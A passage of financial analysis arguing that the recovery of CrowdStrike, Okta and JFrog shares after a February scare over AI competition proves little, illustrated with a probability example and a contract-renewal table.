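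This limits what the rally can show. If investors badly mispriced these companies in February, there is no strong reason to assume that they priced them correctly in December. High multiples also leave the shares more exposed to the next scare, as the earlier valuation example showed.

### What a rebound can and cannot prove

A share price can fall and later recover without having been wrong at any point. Suppose a security company is worth $100 a share if AI companies stay out of its business and $40 if they take it over. An investor who sees a 5% chance of a takeover will pay 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40 = $97. News then raises her estimate to 20%, and the price falls to $88, a loss of 9%. Nine months later the takeover has not happened, her estimate is back at 5%, and the price is back at $97. She was right both to sell at $97 and to buy again later, because an event with a 20% chance fails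 to happen four times out of five.

Showing that the February price was wrong requires evidence about the tool and its forerunners that was available in February. That evidence suggested that Okta and CrowdStrike shares had fallen too far, and the later rally adds little to it.

CrowdStrike's shares needed to rise 20% to recover their two-day loss, and they rose 148% from their close on 24 February. The scare passing can explain the first 20%, but the rest requires later news, such as faster sales growth, which was the opposite of what the most pessimistic sellers had expected. The evidence so far is against anyone who sold in February because they thought customers would soon start to cancel.

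Long contracts make this evidence weaker than it looks, though. A customer in the middle of a three-year subscription can't leave, however good the alternative. Suppose a vendor's contracts come up for renewal evenly through the year and one in ten customers leaves when theirs does. After nine months the effect would be:

| Length of contract | Contracts that have come up for renewal | Recurring revenue lost |
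| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 75% | 7.5% |
| 2 years | 37.5% | 3.8% |
| 3 years | 25% | 2.5% |

With three-year contracts, a company that would otherwise have grown 28% would still report growth of about 25%, which few investors would consider a crisis. Reported revenue changes even later because it is spread over the whole quarter.

New business doesn't have this delay, so CrowdStrike's net new recurring revenue and JFrog's contracted revenue, which both rose by about 60%, are better evidence than the companies' sales. But many of these customers apparently committed to large contracts over several years, which leaves them fewer chances to switch to an AI company's product before 2028 or 2029, even if it becomes clearly better.

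Investors' longer-term fear was about that later period, which accounts for most of a growing company's value. Nine months of results, good or bad, are limited evidence of how companies will do then.
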